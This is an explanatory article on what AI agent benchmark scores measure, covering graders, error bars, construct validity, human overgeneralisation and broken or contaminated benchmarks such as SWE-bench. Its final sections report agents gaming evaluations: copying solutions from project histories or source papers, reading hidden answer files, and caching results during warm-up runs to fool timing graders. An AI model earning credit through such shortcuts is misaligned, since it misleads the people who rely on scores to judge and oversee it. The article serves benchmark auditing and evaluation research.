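# What benchmark scores show about whether AI agents can work on their own

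## What does an agent's benchmark score measure?

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line. Companies use agents to write and repair software, search for information and answer customers. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the agent solved.

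Many people act on that percentage without seeing the tasks. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) notes that AI laboratories promote new models with coding scores and other companies use the same scores to choose tools, and argues that many of the published rankings do not deserve this trust. The scores have risen steeply. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,294 real programming problems, of which the best model at the time solved 1.96%. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset that OpenAI released in 2024, models went from 40% to more than 80% within a year, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. An agent that scores this high clearly has some ability, but how far that ability extends beyond the benchmark's tasks depends on how the benchmark works.

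### One task, from instruction to score

In an invented example from Anthropic's guide, a website has a security hole that lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. The agent receives a copy of the site's code in an isolated computing environment and an instruction to close the hole.

The agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a harness, the software that turns the text into actions. The harness also supplies the prompts and tools, keeps a record of earlier steps, and controls when the agent retries or stops. It first sends the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to read the files that handle logins, and the harness opens them and sends back the contents. The model then outputs requests to change a few lines and run the tests. The harness carries out both and returns the output, which may include an error that leads to another change.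 The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the work is finished or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

The next part is the grader, which can be a program, another AI model or a person. In the login example, the main graders are two small test programs. One tries to log in with an empty password and the other with no password value, and the site must refuse both. The guide adds other graders for illustration, including a check that the security log recorded a blocked login and a second model that rates the quality of the code. Most coding evaluations use only the tests and perhaps the rating. The final state of the system is what counts, because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

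SWE-bench applies the same pattern to real code. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that someone posted on the code-sharing site GitHub and a human programmer later resolved. The system under test gets the text of the issue, which averages about 195 words, and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, plus a larger group (a median of 51) that checks whether everything else still works. The patch must pass them all. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, also includes a reference solution with each task, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), which shows that the task is possible and that at least one correct solution passes the tests.

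A solved task counts as 1 and an unsolved one as 0, and the score is the average. The average doesn't show whether an agent solves the same tasks every time. An agent that always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and an agent with an 80% chance of solving each task both score about 80%, but people would want to manage them differently.

### Four claims that people rest on a score

Someone who quotes a score of 80% may mean any of the following, in rising order of strength:

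1. The agent solved 80% of these tasks.
2. It would solve about 80% of other tasks drawn in the same way.
3. It has the ability in the benchmark's name, for instance "software engineering".
4. It can do that kind of work alone.

Even the claim that an agent solved these particular tasks depends on a sound grader, and graders make mistakes that agents can exploit. To support the claim, an evaluator needs to check the tests and read some of the transcripts, which are full records of what the agent did. Anthropic points out that the claim also applies only to the model and harness together. For example, in the original SWE-bench experiments, Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the issues when an ordinary search program picked the files for it to read, and 4.8% when the researchers supplied the files that the human fix had changed.

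### Other tasks from the same source

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each and solves 80. Its success rate on further tasks from the same source may not be 80%, because these 100 could by chance have been easier or harder than usual. The standard error estimates the typical size of this chance difference. It is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share solved and *n* is the number of independently drawn tasks. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score, from roughly 72% to 88%. If evaluators drew many sets of 100 tasks and computed such an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the agent's true success rate on that source.

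A hundred tasks is a realistic size for a benchmark. The three benchmarks used for the coding index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* had 132, 66 and 124 tasks in November 2026. With 66 tasks and one attempt at each, the interval around a score of 80% would run from about 70% to 90%.

Artificial Analysis averages three attempts per task, which may reduce the standard error less than one would expect. For the agent with an 80% chance on every task, three attempts at each of 100 tasks amount to 300 independent trials, and the standard error falls from 4 points to 2.3. For the agent that always solves the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20, the repeats add no information, and the standard error stays at 4. Only adding tasks would reduce it, and halving it would take four times as many.

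The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has separate names for the two readings of a score. As the trade outlet Executive Gov summarises them, benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. NIST notes that evaluators often report a plain average without saying which they mean. The difference affects the error bars. For the agent that always solves the same 80 tasks, the uncertainty is zero for benchmark accuracy but 4 points for generalized accuracy.

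"Similar" has a narrow meaning here. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular projects in the programming language Python. They kept accepted changes that resolved an issue and also altered the project's tests, then dropped any that would not install or did not make at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty. With that many tasks, a score of 80% has a standard error of only 0.8 points, but this applies only to problems that pass the same filter. Even then, the formula understates the uncertainty if the score is meant to represent Python projects in general, because tasks from one project resemble each other and there are only 12 projects. The interval does not cover work on neglected codebases or problems for which nobody wrote a test, and adding more tasks from the same filter would narrow it without changing that.

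### From tasks to an ability

Psychologists call a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, a construct. Software engineering ability is also a construct. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the construct that its users say it measures.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained the idea with an imaginary test, X. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.) A psychologist who only wants to predict sweating can use that correlation without deciding what X measures. But if the psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone could object that it might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students may also sweat when they fail. More evidence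 can help decide between these explanations. X also correlates with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains this pattern much better than ambition does.

Cronbach and Meehl argued that people need a general notion of what a test measures, because they use tests to make forecasts about new situations for which nobody has yet measured a correlation. A company choosing a coding agent is in that position, because its own code is not in the benchmark. Cronbach and Meehl were answering the psychologist Anne Anastasi, whom they quote as calling it pure speculation to claim that a test measures anything beyond a specific criterion. A reader who applied her view to agents would treat a score of 80% on SWE-bench as a fact about SWE-bench only.

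Several kinds of evidence can support inferring an agent's ability from its score on a set of tasks. Content evidence shows that the tasks are a fair sample of the work. To provide it, the test's makers define the full range of tasks the work involves and sample from it systematically. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, asks whether a benchmark of "agentic tool use" samples the full range of tool use or only the part that a program can easily score. Predictive evidence is a correlation between the score and some later performance that matters in its own right. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks may still use a block test if it predicts good work. Likewise, a benchmark could be useful without resembling the job, and resemblance doesn't guarantee that its scores predict performance.

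Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of one ability. There are many benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that their scores should agree to some degree if they all measure the same thing. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) showed that agreement is not enough. It also asked for discriminant evidence, meaning weaker correlations with tests of other things. Its classic example of a test that lacked this evidence is a 1930s test of "social intelligence". In the paper's analysis, three parts of that test correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with parts of an ordinary mental test that used the same kind of exercise, so the test did not measure a separate social ability. Similarly, if benchmarks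 of coding, web research and customer service all ranked agents in the same order, the three scores might reflect one general ability, or merely skill at working in a test harness.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, so one test can support one interpretation and fail another. Messick named two ways for an interpretation to go wrong. The test may miss important parts of the construct, as a programming benchmark does if it never requires the agent to decide what to build. Or something irrelevant may raise or lower scores, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. Irrelevant factors have affected AI benchmark scores in both directions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains that OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified because faults in the original made some tasks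 impossible, then dropped it in February 2026 because of flawed tests and because benchmark material had leaked into models' training data. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, argue that a score supports a claim about a capability only when success on the task required that capability.

Agent benchmarks also tend to be narrow, for a reason Messick saw in human testing. Realistic tasks take a long time, so a test can include only a few, and these cover less than hundreds of short questions would.

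### What benchmark makers supply in practice

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often benchmark makers provide this sort of evidence. They selected 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts answered a fixed list of questions about the papers.

| Question about the benchmark | Share of the 445 |
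|---|---|
| Does the paper define what it measures? | 78.2% |
| Does it use complete real-world tasks? | under 10% |
| Does it draw any tasks at random from a defined range? | 17.1% |
| Does it use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results? | 16.0% |
| Does it offer evidence that the benchmark is valid? | 53.4% |

The first figure makes the field look better than it is, because 47.8% of the definitions concerned notions with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". The low figure for random sampling matters more for agents' scores. The formula for the standard error assumes a random draw, so for most benchmarks the interval is a rough guide even to tasks of the same kind. Bean and colleagues illustrate the practical effect with AIME, a school mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score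 on it would not predict performance with larger numbers. They also examined GSM8K, a popular set of word problems, and judged it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but had reservations about readers treating a result on "math problems" as evidence of "logical reasoning".

These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also covers language-model tests of all kinds, few of them for agents, and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, there is little sign that agent benchmarks are better. Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in 7 of 10 popular agent benchmarks, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes consistent practices for valid AI evaluation as only beginning to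 emerge.

### Doing the work alone

An agent might have programming ability and still be unable to do a programming job. Autonomous competence means doing a kind of work to an acceptable standard, across the normal variety of tasks it involves, without needing a person to rescue it. Messick held that when a score is put to a practical use, such as judging this competence, general evidence of validity may not be enough, and test users may also need evidence that the score is relevant to their purpose and useful in their setting.

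Good test design makes it harder to measure whether an agent can work on its own. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on any attempt at a task, and that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. This is sensible, because an agent should not fail because of a vague question. But a lot of ordinary work begins with a vague question, and part of the job is to find out what the customer wants. A person has usually done that part before the task is used in a benchmark.

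Failures also have different consequences at work than in a test, where 20 failures out of 100 only lower the score. At work, unless the agent recognises its own failures, someone must check all 100 results to find the 20 bad ones, and then the agent is not working alone. To show that an agent can work alone, evaluators would have to observe it on tasks as they arrive, without selecting suitable ones, count every time a person stepped in, and ask the people who need the results whether they are good enough. Few benchmark papers do anything close to this. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 31.2% of papers compared their benchmark with any more realistic setting.

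## Why do people credit a high-scoring agent with more than was tested?

Many people who read that an agent solves programming problems think of people who can solve them, and assume, without waiting for a comparison with real work, that the agent can do the rest of a programmer's job as well. The roboticist Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, described this as confusing performance with competence.

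In Brooks's example, a person says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park. Anyone would expect that person to know what shape a frisbee is and whether people can eat one. An image-labelling program of 2017 could produce the same caption but answer neither question. Brooks later stated the point as a law in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*: when an AI system performs a task, observers immediately estimate its competence in related areas, usually far too high.

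The example is dated, because current models answer questions about frisbees easily. Brooks's view that AI competence tends to be very narrow also fits these models poorly. But the inference can also go wrong with a broadly capable system, if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from a person's.

### Why the guess works for people

Pupils who do well in one school subject tend to do well in the others, so a good mark in mathematics is some evidence that the pupil reads well. Psychologists have found the same pattern across a wide range of mental tests.

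Test makers also leave out most of what a job requires because they can take it for granted. An accountancy exam does not check whether candidates can remember yesterday's conversation or will ask when an instruction makes no sense. Nearly every adult who could pass the exam can do these things. If the examiners find that people who pass do good work, their finding is about people who also have the untested abilities.

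An AI model may lack abilities that people assume come with a high score. For instance, it has no memory of yesterday's conversation unless the harness stores one. Models can also differ from people in which tasks they find hard. Most people find certain visual puzzles trivial and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so a model's success on a question people find hard is weak evidence that it can answer one they find easy. A model may also have had unusual preparation for the test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare some models to a school student whose teachers drill for the SAT, the American college entrance test.

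Tests can still be useful for machines, but evidence from human test-takers does not automatically apply to them. *ADELE technical blog*, a page on AI evaluation methods, compares this to psychologists' existing use of different tests for children and adults.

### What people expect after seeing one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another. They first observed that people choose which questions to give a model. A benchmark score is the sum of *p*(*x*) × *t*(*x*) over all questions *x*, where *p*(*x*) is the fixed weight of a question in the test and *t*(*x*) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When people use the model, the weight becomes *h*(*x*|*f*), which depends on the model *f* and on what people believe it can do.

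Crediting a model with untested abilities can make a lower-scoring model perform better in use. Suppose that model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. B can answer everything that A can and more, so it scores at least as high on any fixed test. A user who tries both may correctly conclude that A is only good for arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that B can do all three. If the user then gives A only arithmetic and gives B equal numbers of each kind of question, A gets 100% right and B gets 67%. Vafa and colleagues proved that for any such pair of models, provided neither gets everything right or everything wrong, some pattern of use makes the weaker one perform better.

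To find out what people infer from a model's answers, Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey with questions from 79 tasks. Of these tasks, 57 came from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions on academic and professional subjects, and 22 came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen because language models found them difficult. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such predictions.

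People did not change their minds for most random pairs of questions. They saw no connection, for example, between a question about a television sitcom and basic arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs likely to produce a change, and trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change their beliefs. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the earlier answer was right. This shows that people's generalisations follow a pattern. By BERT's estimates, people are also more likely to revise a belief after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

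The models often did not follow this pattern. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly calculated a quantity in economics but then got plain arithmetic wrong. It also answered one football puzzle about players' positions correctly but failed another with almost the same wording. In both cases, seeing the correct answer made people more confident that the model would get the other question right.

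Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well people's expectations matched their answers. If a person gives a model a probability *b* of being right, the model earns *b* when it is right and *α*(1 − *b*) when it is wrong. The weight *α* represents the cost of mistakes. A value of 1 suits a user who would hand over a question at 50% confidence, and a value of 99 suits one who would insist on 99%. Dividing by the largest possible total puts the results on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of the eight models show the trend:

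| Model | 50% confidence | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, ranked first at 50% and last at 99%, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, did the reverse. At the strictest setting, nearly all the credit comes from questions the model gets wrong, so the score measures how much people doubted the model when they should have. GPT-4's score of 0.379 implies that people still gave it roughly a 60% chance of answering correctly on the questions it failed. This is probably because a strong model's answers are mostly right, so the one answer a person sees is usually reassuring. People see more mistakes from a weak model and trust it less.

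The reversal is small, though. At 99%, only 0.013 separates the best model from the worst. The figures come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, with BERT estimating what people would believe. People in the survey delegated no real work, and each saw only one answer before judging. The models date from 2023 or earlier and answered exam questions, whereas an agent's user can often watch it work for hours. The survey gives good evidence that people generalise in a regular way that does not match where models fail, but weaker evidence that stronger models do more harm as a result. Vafa and colleagues also expect people's generalisations to change as they get to know the models better.

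### Benchmarks with the names of whole abilities

Someone reading a leaderboard may see none of the agent's answers, only a score next to the benchmark's name. That name often suggests that the benchmark covers a lot. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to hold everything in the world. Its rooms have labels like "The Carrot Room", and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

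Raji and colleagues describe collections of tasks like GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) as "samples of convenience". GLUE's makers asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals. They removed tasks with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement, which left about nine. All are in English and involve single sentences or pairs of sentences. The makers did not base their choice on a theory of what language understanding consists of, and the collection does not systematically test skills such as handling negation.

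Their other main case is ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. One of its creators described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, but 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Claims about benchmark results also went beyond what was tested. When a Microsoft model passed the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, in January 2021, the company called this an important milestone toward general AI.

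Raji and colleagues want researchers to keep using benchmarks, but they want each one to test a concrete, well-defined task and to be described accurately. They doubt that larger collections would help, since these would still cover only part of the world. Their paper is a position paper, so it documents how people present benchmarks but does not measure how far readers are misled.

Part of the argument also assumes that systems that do well at one thing tend to do well at most others. If that is true, even a haphazard collection of tasks will measure something broad. If abilities were independent of one another, scores on nine tasks chosen for convenience would be very weak evidence of general language ability.

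### The case for generalising from a score

Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.68 means that whichever of two models does better on one benchmark also does better on another about three times in four, compared with one time in two by chance.

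Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single weighted sum of scores, chosen to account for as much of the variation between models as possible, accounts for about half of it. The heaviest weights are all positive and fairly similar. For example, a test of graduate-level science has a weight of 0.30, and the coding test SWE-bench Verified has 0.23. So people who expect a model with a high coding score to be good at science as well are relying on a real pattern.

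The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this regularity to put models on one scale. By June 2026 it combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A plain average would be unfair because few models have taken all the tests and some tests are much harder than others. Educational testers use *item response theory* to handle the same problem when students sit different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, adapts that approach.

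The method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α* (unrelated to the *α* in the survey). As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises from there. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. A computer program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores. Because some models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, it is possible to compare two models that have no test in common.

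The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are relative to those two. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it later that month. At 174, the formula predicts scores of 91% on WeirdML and more than 99% on ARC-AGI, so these two tests are no longer much use for comparing the leading models.

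### What the correlation leaves open

A correlation between scores on two kinds of task shows whether agents that do better on one also tend to do better on the other. It can be perfect even if every agent is much worse at one kind. Suppose three agents solve 40%, 60% and 80% of a set of coding tasks, and 5%, 10% and 15% of a set of customer complaints. The correlation is exactly 1, and the best coder is also the best at complaints, but it still fails 85% of them. The correlation can help someone choose which agent to try first, but it doesn't show whether that agent is good enough for the job.

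The leading models score unevenly across domains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, on the scale as it stood then. On software benchmarks alone, Fable led with 167 to Astra's 164. A company that chose a coding agent by overall score would have picked the weaker of the two for coding.

Benchmark scores correlate partly because newer AI models tend to beat older ones at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 14, because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but the relation mostly disappears within one school class. One of the benchmarks that Epoch AI compared covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and nearly any test would put those two in the same order. Buyers usually choose between models released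 within a few months of each other, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may disagree more about these. Some of its correlations are also based on as few as five models with scores on both benchmarks.

It is harder to explain why the scores correlate at all. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But on work that no benchmark covers, a model with a high index should also be good in the deep world, whereas in the contingent world it would be good only if its developer had trained it for something similar.

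Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent view. After general capability, the next largest pattern in its data separates models that are good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The models that fit this pattern best are all versions of Claude, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not automatically make its models exceptional at mathematics. The pattern is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI does not regard it as strong evidence.

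Other researchers disagree about how many abilities there are. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues, which found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), with one by Ilic from the same year, which found a single factor. More benchmarks of the usual sort may not settle the question. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that has not leaked into their training data, and checking whether the scores still follow the general index. Outsiders can't easily design such a test because they don't know what the training data contained.

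The index also leaves out work that nobody has found a way to score, such as deciding which project is worth doing, because it includes only benchmarks that give a score between 0 and 1. Such work might share the general factor, but correlations among the existing benchmarks cannot show that it does.

People who use the newest models report both great breadth and odd gaps. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, gave Fable 5.2 a small keyboard with no public instructions, and it worked out how to control the lights and wrote six playable games on the first try. Mollick also asked it to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The research was accurate, but the first version was joyless and the second was childish, and the model noticed neither fault until Mollick pointed it out. These are one user's impressions, and Mollick admits that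 some of the trouble may have been unclear instructions. A person with the scholarship to build that course would probably have noticed that it was dull. And when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

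## Can an agent earn the score without the ability?

Comparing benchmark scores is only useful if agents got them by doing the tasks, and agents can sometimes score well in other ways. In the airline part of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, some simulated customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should leave those bookings unchanged. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that always returned an empty response. It passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%.

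Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound benchmark. An agent should be able to do a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should give credit if and only if the agent has done the task. In τ-bench, the grader correctly recorded that the booking had not changed, but an agent that knew nothing about ticket rules could get that result.

The researchers turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which includes points such as whether the agent can read the answers. When they applied it to ten popular benchmarks, seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. On one of them, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the work. These results show how much credit an agent could get without the ability. The agents on the leaderboards may have got far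 less of their credit that way.

### Tests that pass wrong work or fail correct work

A test program checks only the cases its writer thought of. For example, one common step in neural networks turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A tester who tries only negative numbers can't tell a correct program from one that always returns zero. On KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics chips, Zhu and colleagues found that incomplete testing overstated agents' success by 31 percentage points.

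Earlier work reported that agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with incorrect patches. Because scores near the top are close together, this made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. Project maintainers would also reject some patches that pass every test, as the evaluation organisation METR (2026) found when four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches.

Tests can also fail correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description did not. One set of tests required a function to have the name the original programmer chose, so a solution that did the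 same job under another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One of these tasks came from a code change that fixed three problems, and the tests checked all three although the description mentioned only one.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tasks could account for most of the remaining failures.

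OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but later audited that one too. By then the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers per task separately reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

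If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have weak tests that accept incomplete work, but the engineers named this as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark. By their count of broken tasks, the model must have passed broken tasks making up at least 14% of the benchmark, so it probably also passed some tests that required things the description didn't mention. It may have guessed these requirements from the surrounding code or already known the answer.

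### Answers seen in training

Developers train models on public text and code, including the projects from which SWE-bench takes its tasks, so a model's training data may contain the answers. Researchers call this contamination.

OpenAI first noticed this problem in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One required a new setting with a particular name, though the task description did not state this requirement. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

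OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified, using up to 15 turns per task to draw out what each had memorized. The models were a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Because GPT-5 had access to the correct fix and could have revealed it, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. All three models reproduced the fix or the exact wording of the task description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's ID.

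This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. The 31 nearly impossible tasks, out of 500, are worth 6.2 percentage points. The gain from memory could be smaller, because some of those solutions may have been good guesses, or larger, because memory may also have helped with tasks whose tests were sound. OpenAI concludes that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflects exposure to it during training. It mentions evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but doesn't say how much better.

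Contamination helps a model more when the tests are faulty. If a test requires a name that the description doesn't give, a model that remembers the original fix will pass, while an equally good programmer who has never seen the fix will probably fail. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete fix.

### Answers and grader files within reach

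Agents can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Shao and colleagues looked for shortcuts of this kind in the records of 2,385 runs on 15 agent benchmarks. For each run they asked whether the test setup left a shortcut open, whether the agent used it, and whether the agent got credit as a result. An AI judge, GPT-5.5, proposed the answers. It had to cite particular events and files, and the researchers' system checked these citations against the records. Where a fair comparison existed, they also calculated how much the shortcut inflated the score:

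*G* = *S*<sub>exploit</sub> − *S*<sub>intended</sub>

Here *S*<sub>exploit</sub> is the score with the shortcut and *S*<sub>intended</sub> is the score on the same task without it.

On Frontier Science, a benchmark of research questions, 67.0% of the 494 passing runs got credit through a shortcut, usually by finding the paper the question was based on and copying from it. Runs that closely matched a source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403, a gap *G* of 0.447. The runs may have differed in other ways, so copying might not explain the whole gap. Finding the right paper is a useful research skill, but it is a problem here because readers take the score as evidence that the agent can work out the answer independently.

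AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks, has almost the same figure, 66.7%, but it means something different. It is the share of tasks where a shortcut was open, whether or not the agent used it. The 24 exposed tasks had these main causes:

| What left the shortcut open | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The grading process could reward something other than the intended work | 11 |
| The agent could read hidden answers or settings | 8 |
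| The solution was public | 4 |
| The test data followed a predictable pattern | 1 |

The grading process and hidden information that agents can read account for 19 of the 24. The same mistakes recur across tasks, which suggests a few changes to how the tasks are built would fix most of them.

Some agents did the work even when the task left a way to avoid it. One task was to write a fast program for matching the records in two tables, and the expected results were stored where the agent could read them. The agent never opened them and wrote a real matching program. In another task, the grader timed a sorting program on the same data five times, so a program could have reused earlier results, but the agent's program sorted the data each time. However, when the task was to search for an efficient sorting network (a fixed sequence of comparisons), the agent got full marks by submitting a published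 design already known to be the best. The matching and sorting scores are good evidence of ability for these runs, but the same scores from another agent might not be.

The overall counts are less certain than the individual cases. For five of the benchmarks, the researchers examined only runs that already looked suspicious, so the rates don't apply to those benchmarks as a whole. They also checked the judge against 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled. It flagged 29 of 38 cases of copying and 2 of 12 genuine solutions, so the true rate of copying may be higher than reported.

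### State carried from one run to the next

If evaluators don't clear everything left over from earlier work before each attempt, an agent may benefit from what remains. Zhu and colleagues cite a fault in KernelBench that left correct answers in the graphics chip's memory, where an agent's program could reach them.

Shao and colleagues built a test to show how innocent code can look when it earns a score this way. The grader ran a program a few times to warm up, then timed it on the same inputs. An agent's program saved its results during the warm-up and, during the timed run, looked them up in about 0.009 milliseconds. Programmers often save results this way, so someone who read the code without knowing how the timing worked would see nothing wrong.

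It can be hard to say what counts as a shortcut. In one command-line task, an agent had to write a program that fights other programs in a simulated computer. Its program tried two strategies in the early rounds, recorded which one won, and used that one for the rest. Shao and colleagues treat this as a shortcut because the agent tuned the program to the exact grading procedure, in which memory persisted and the opponent stayed the same for 100 rounds. But one could argue that adapting to an opponent is part of the skill.

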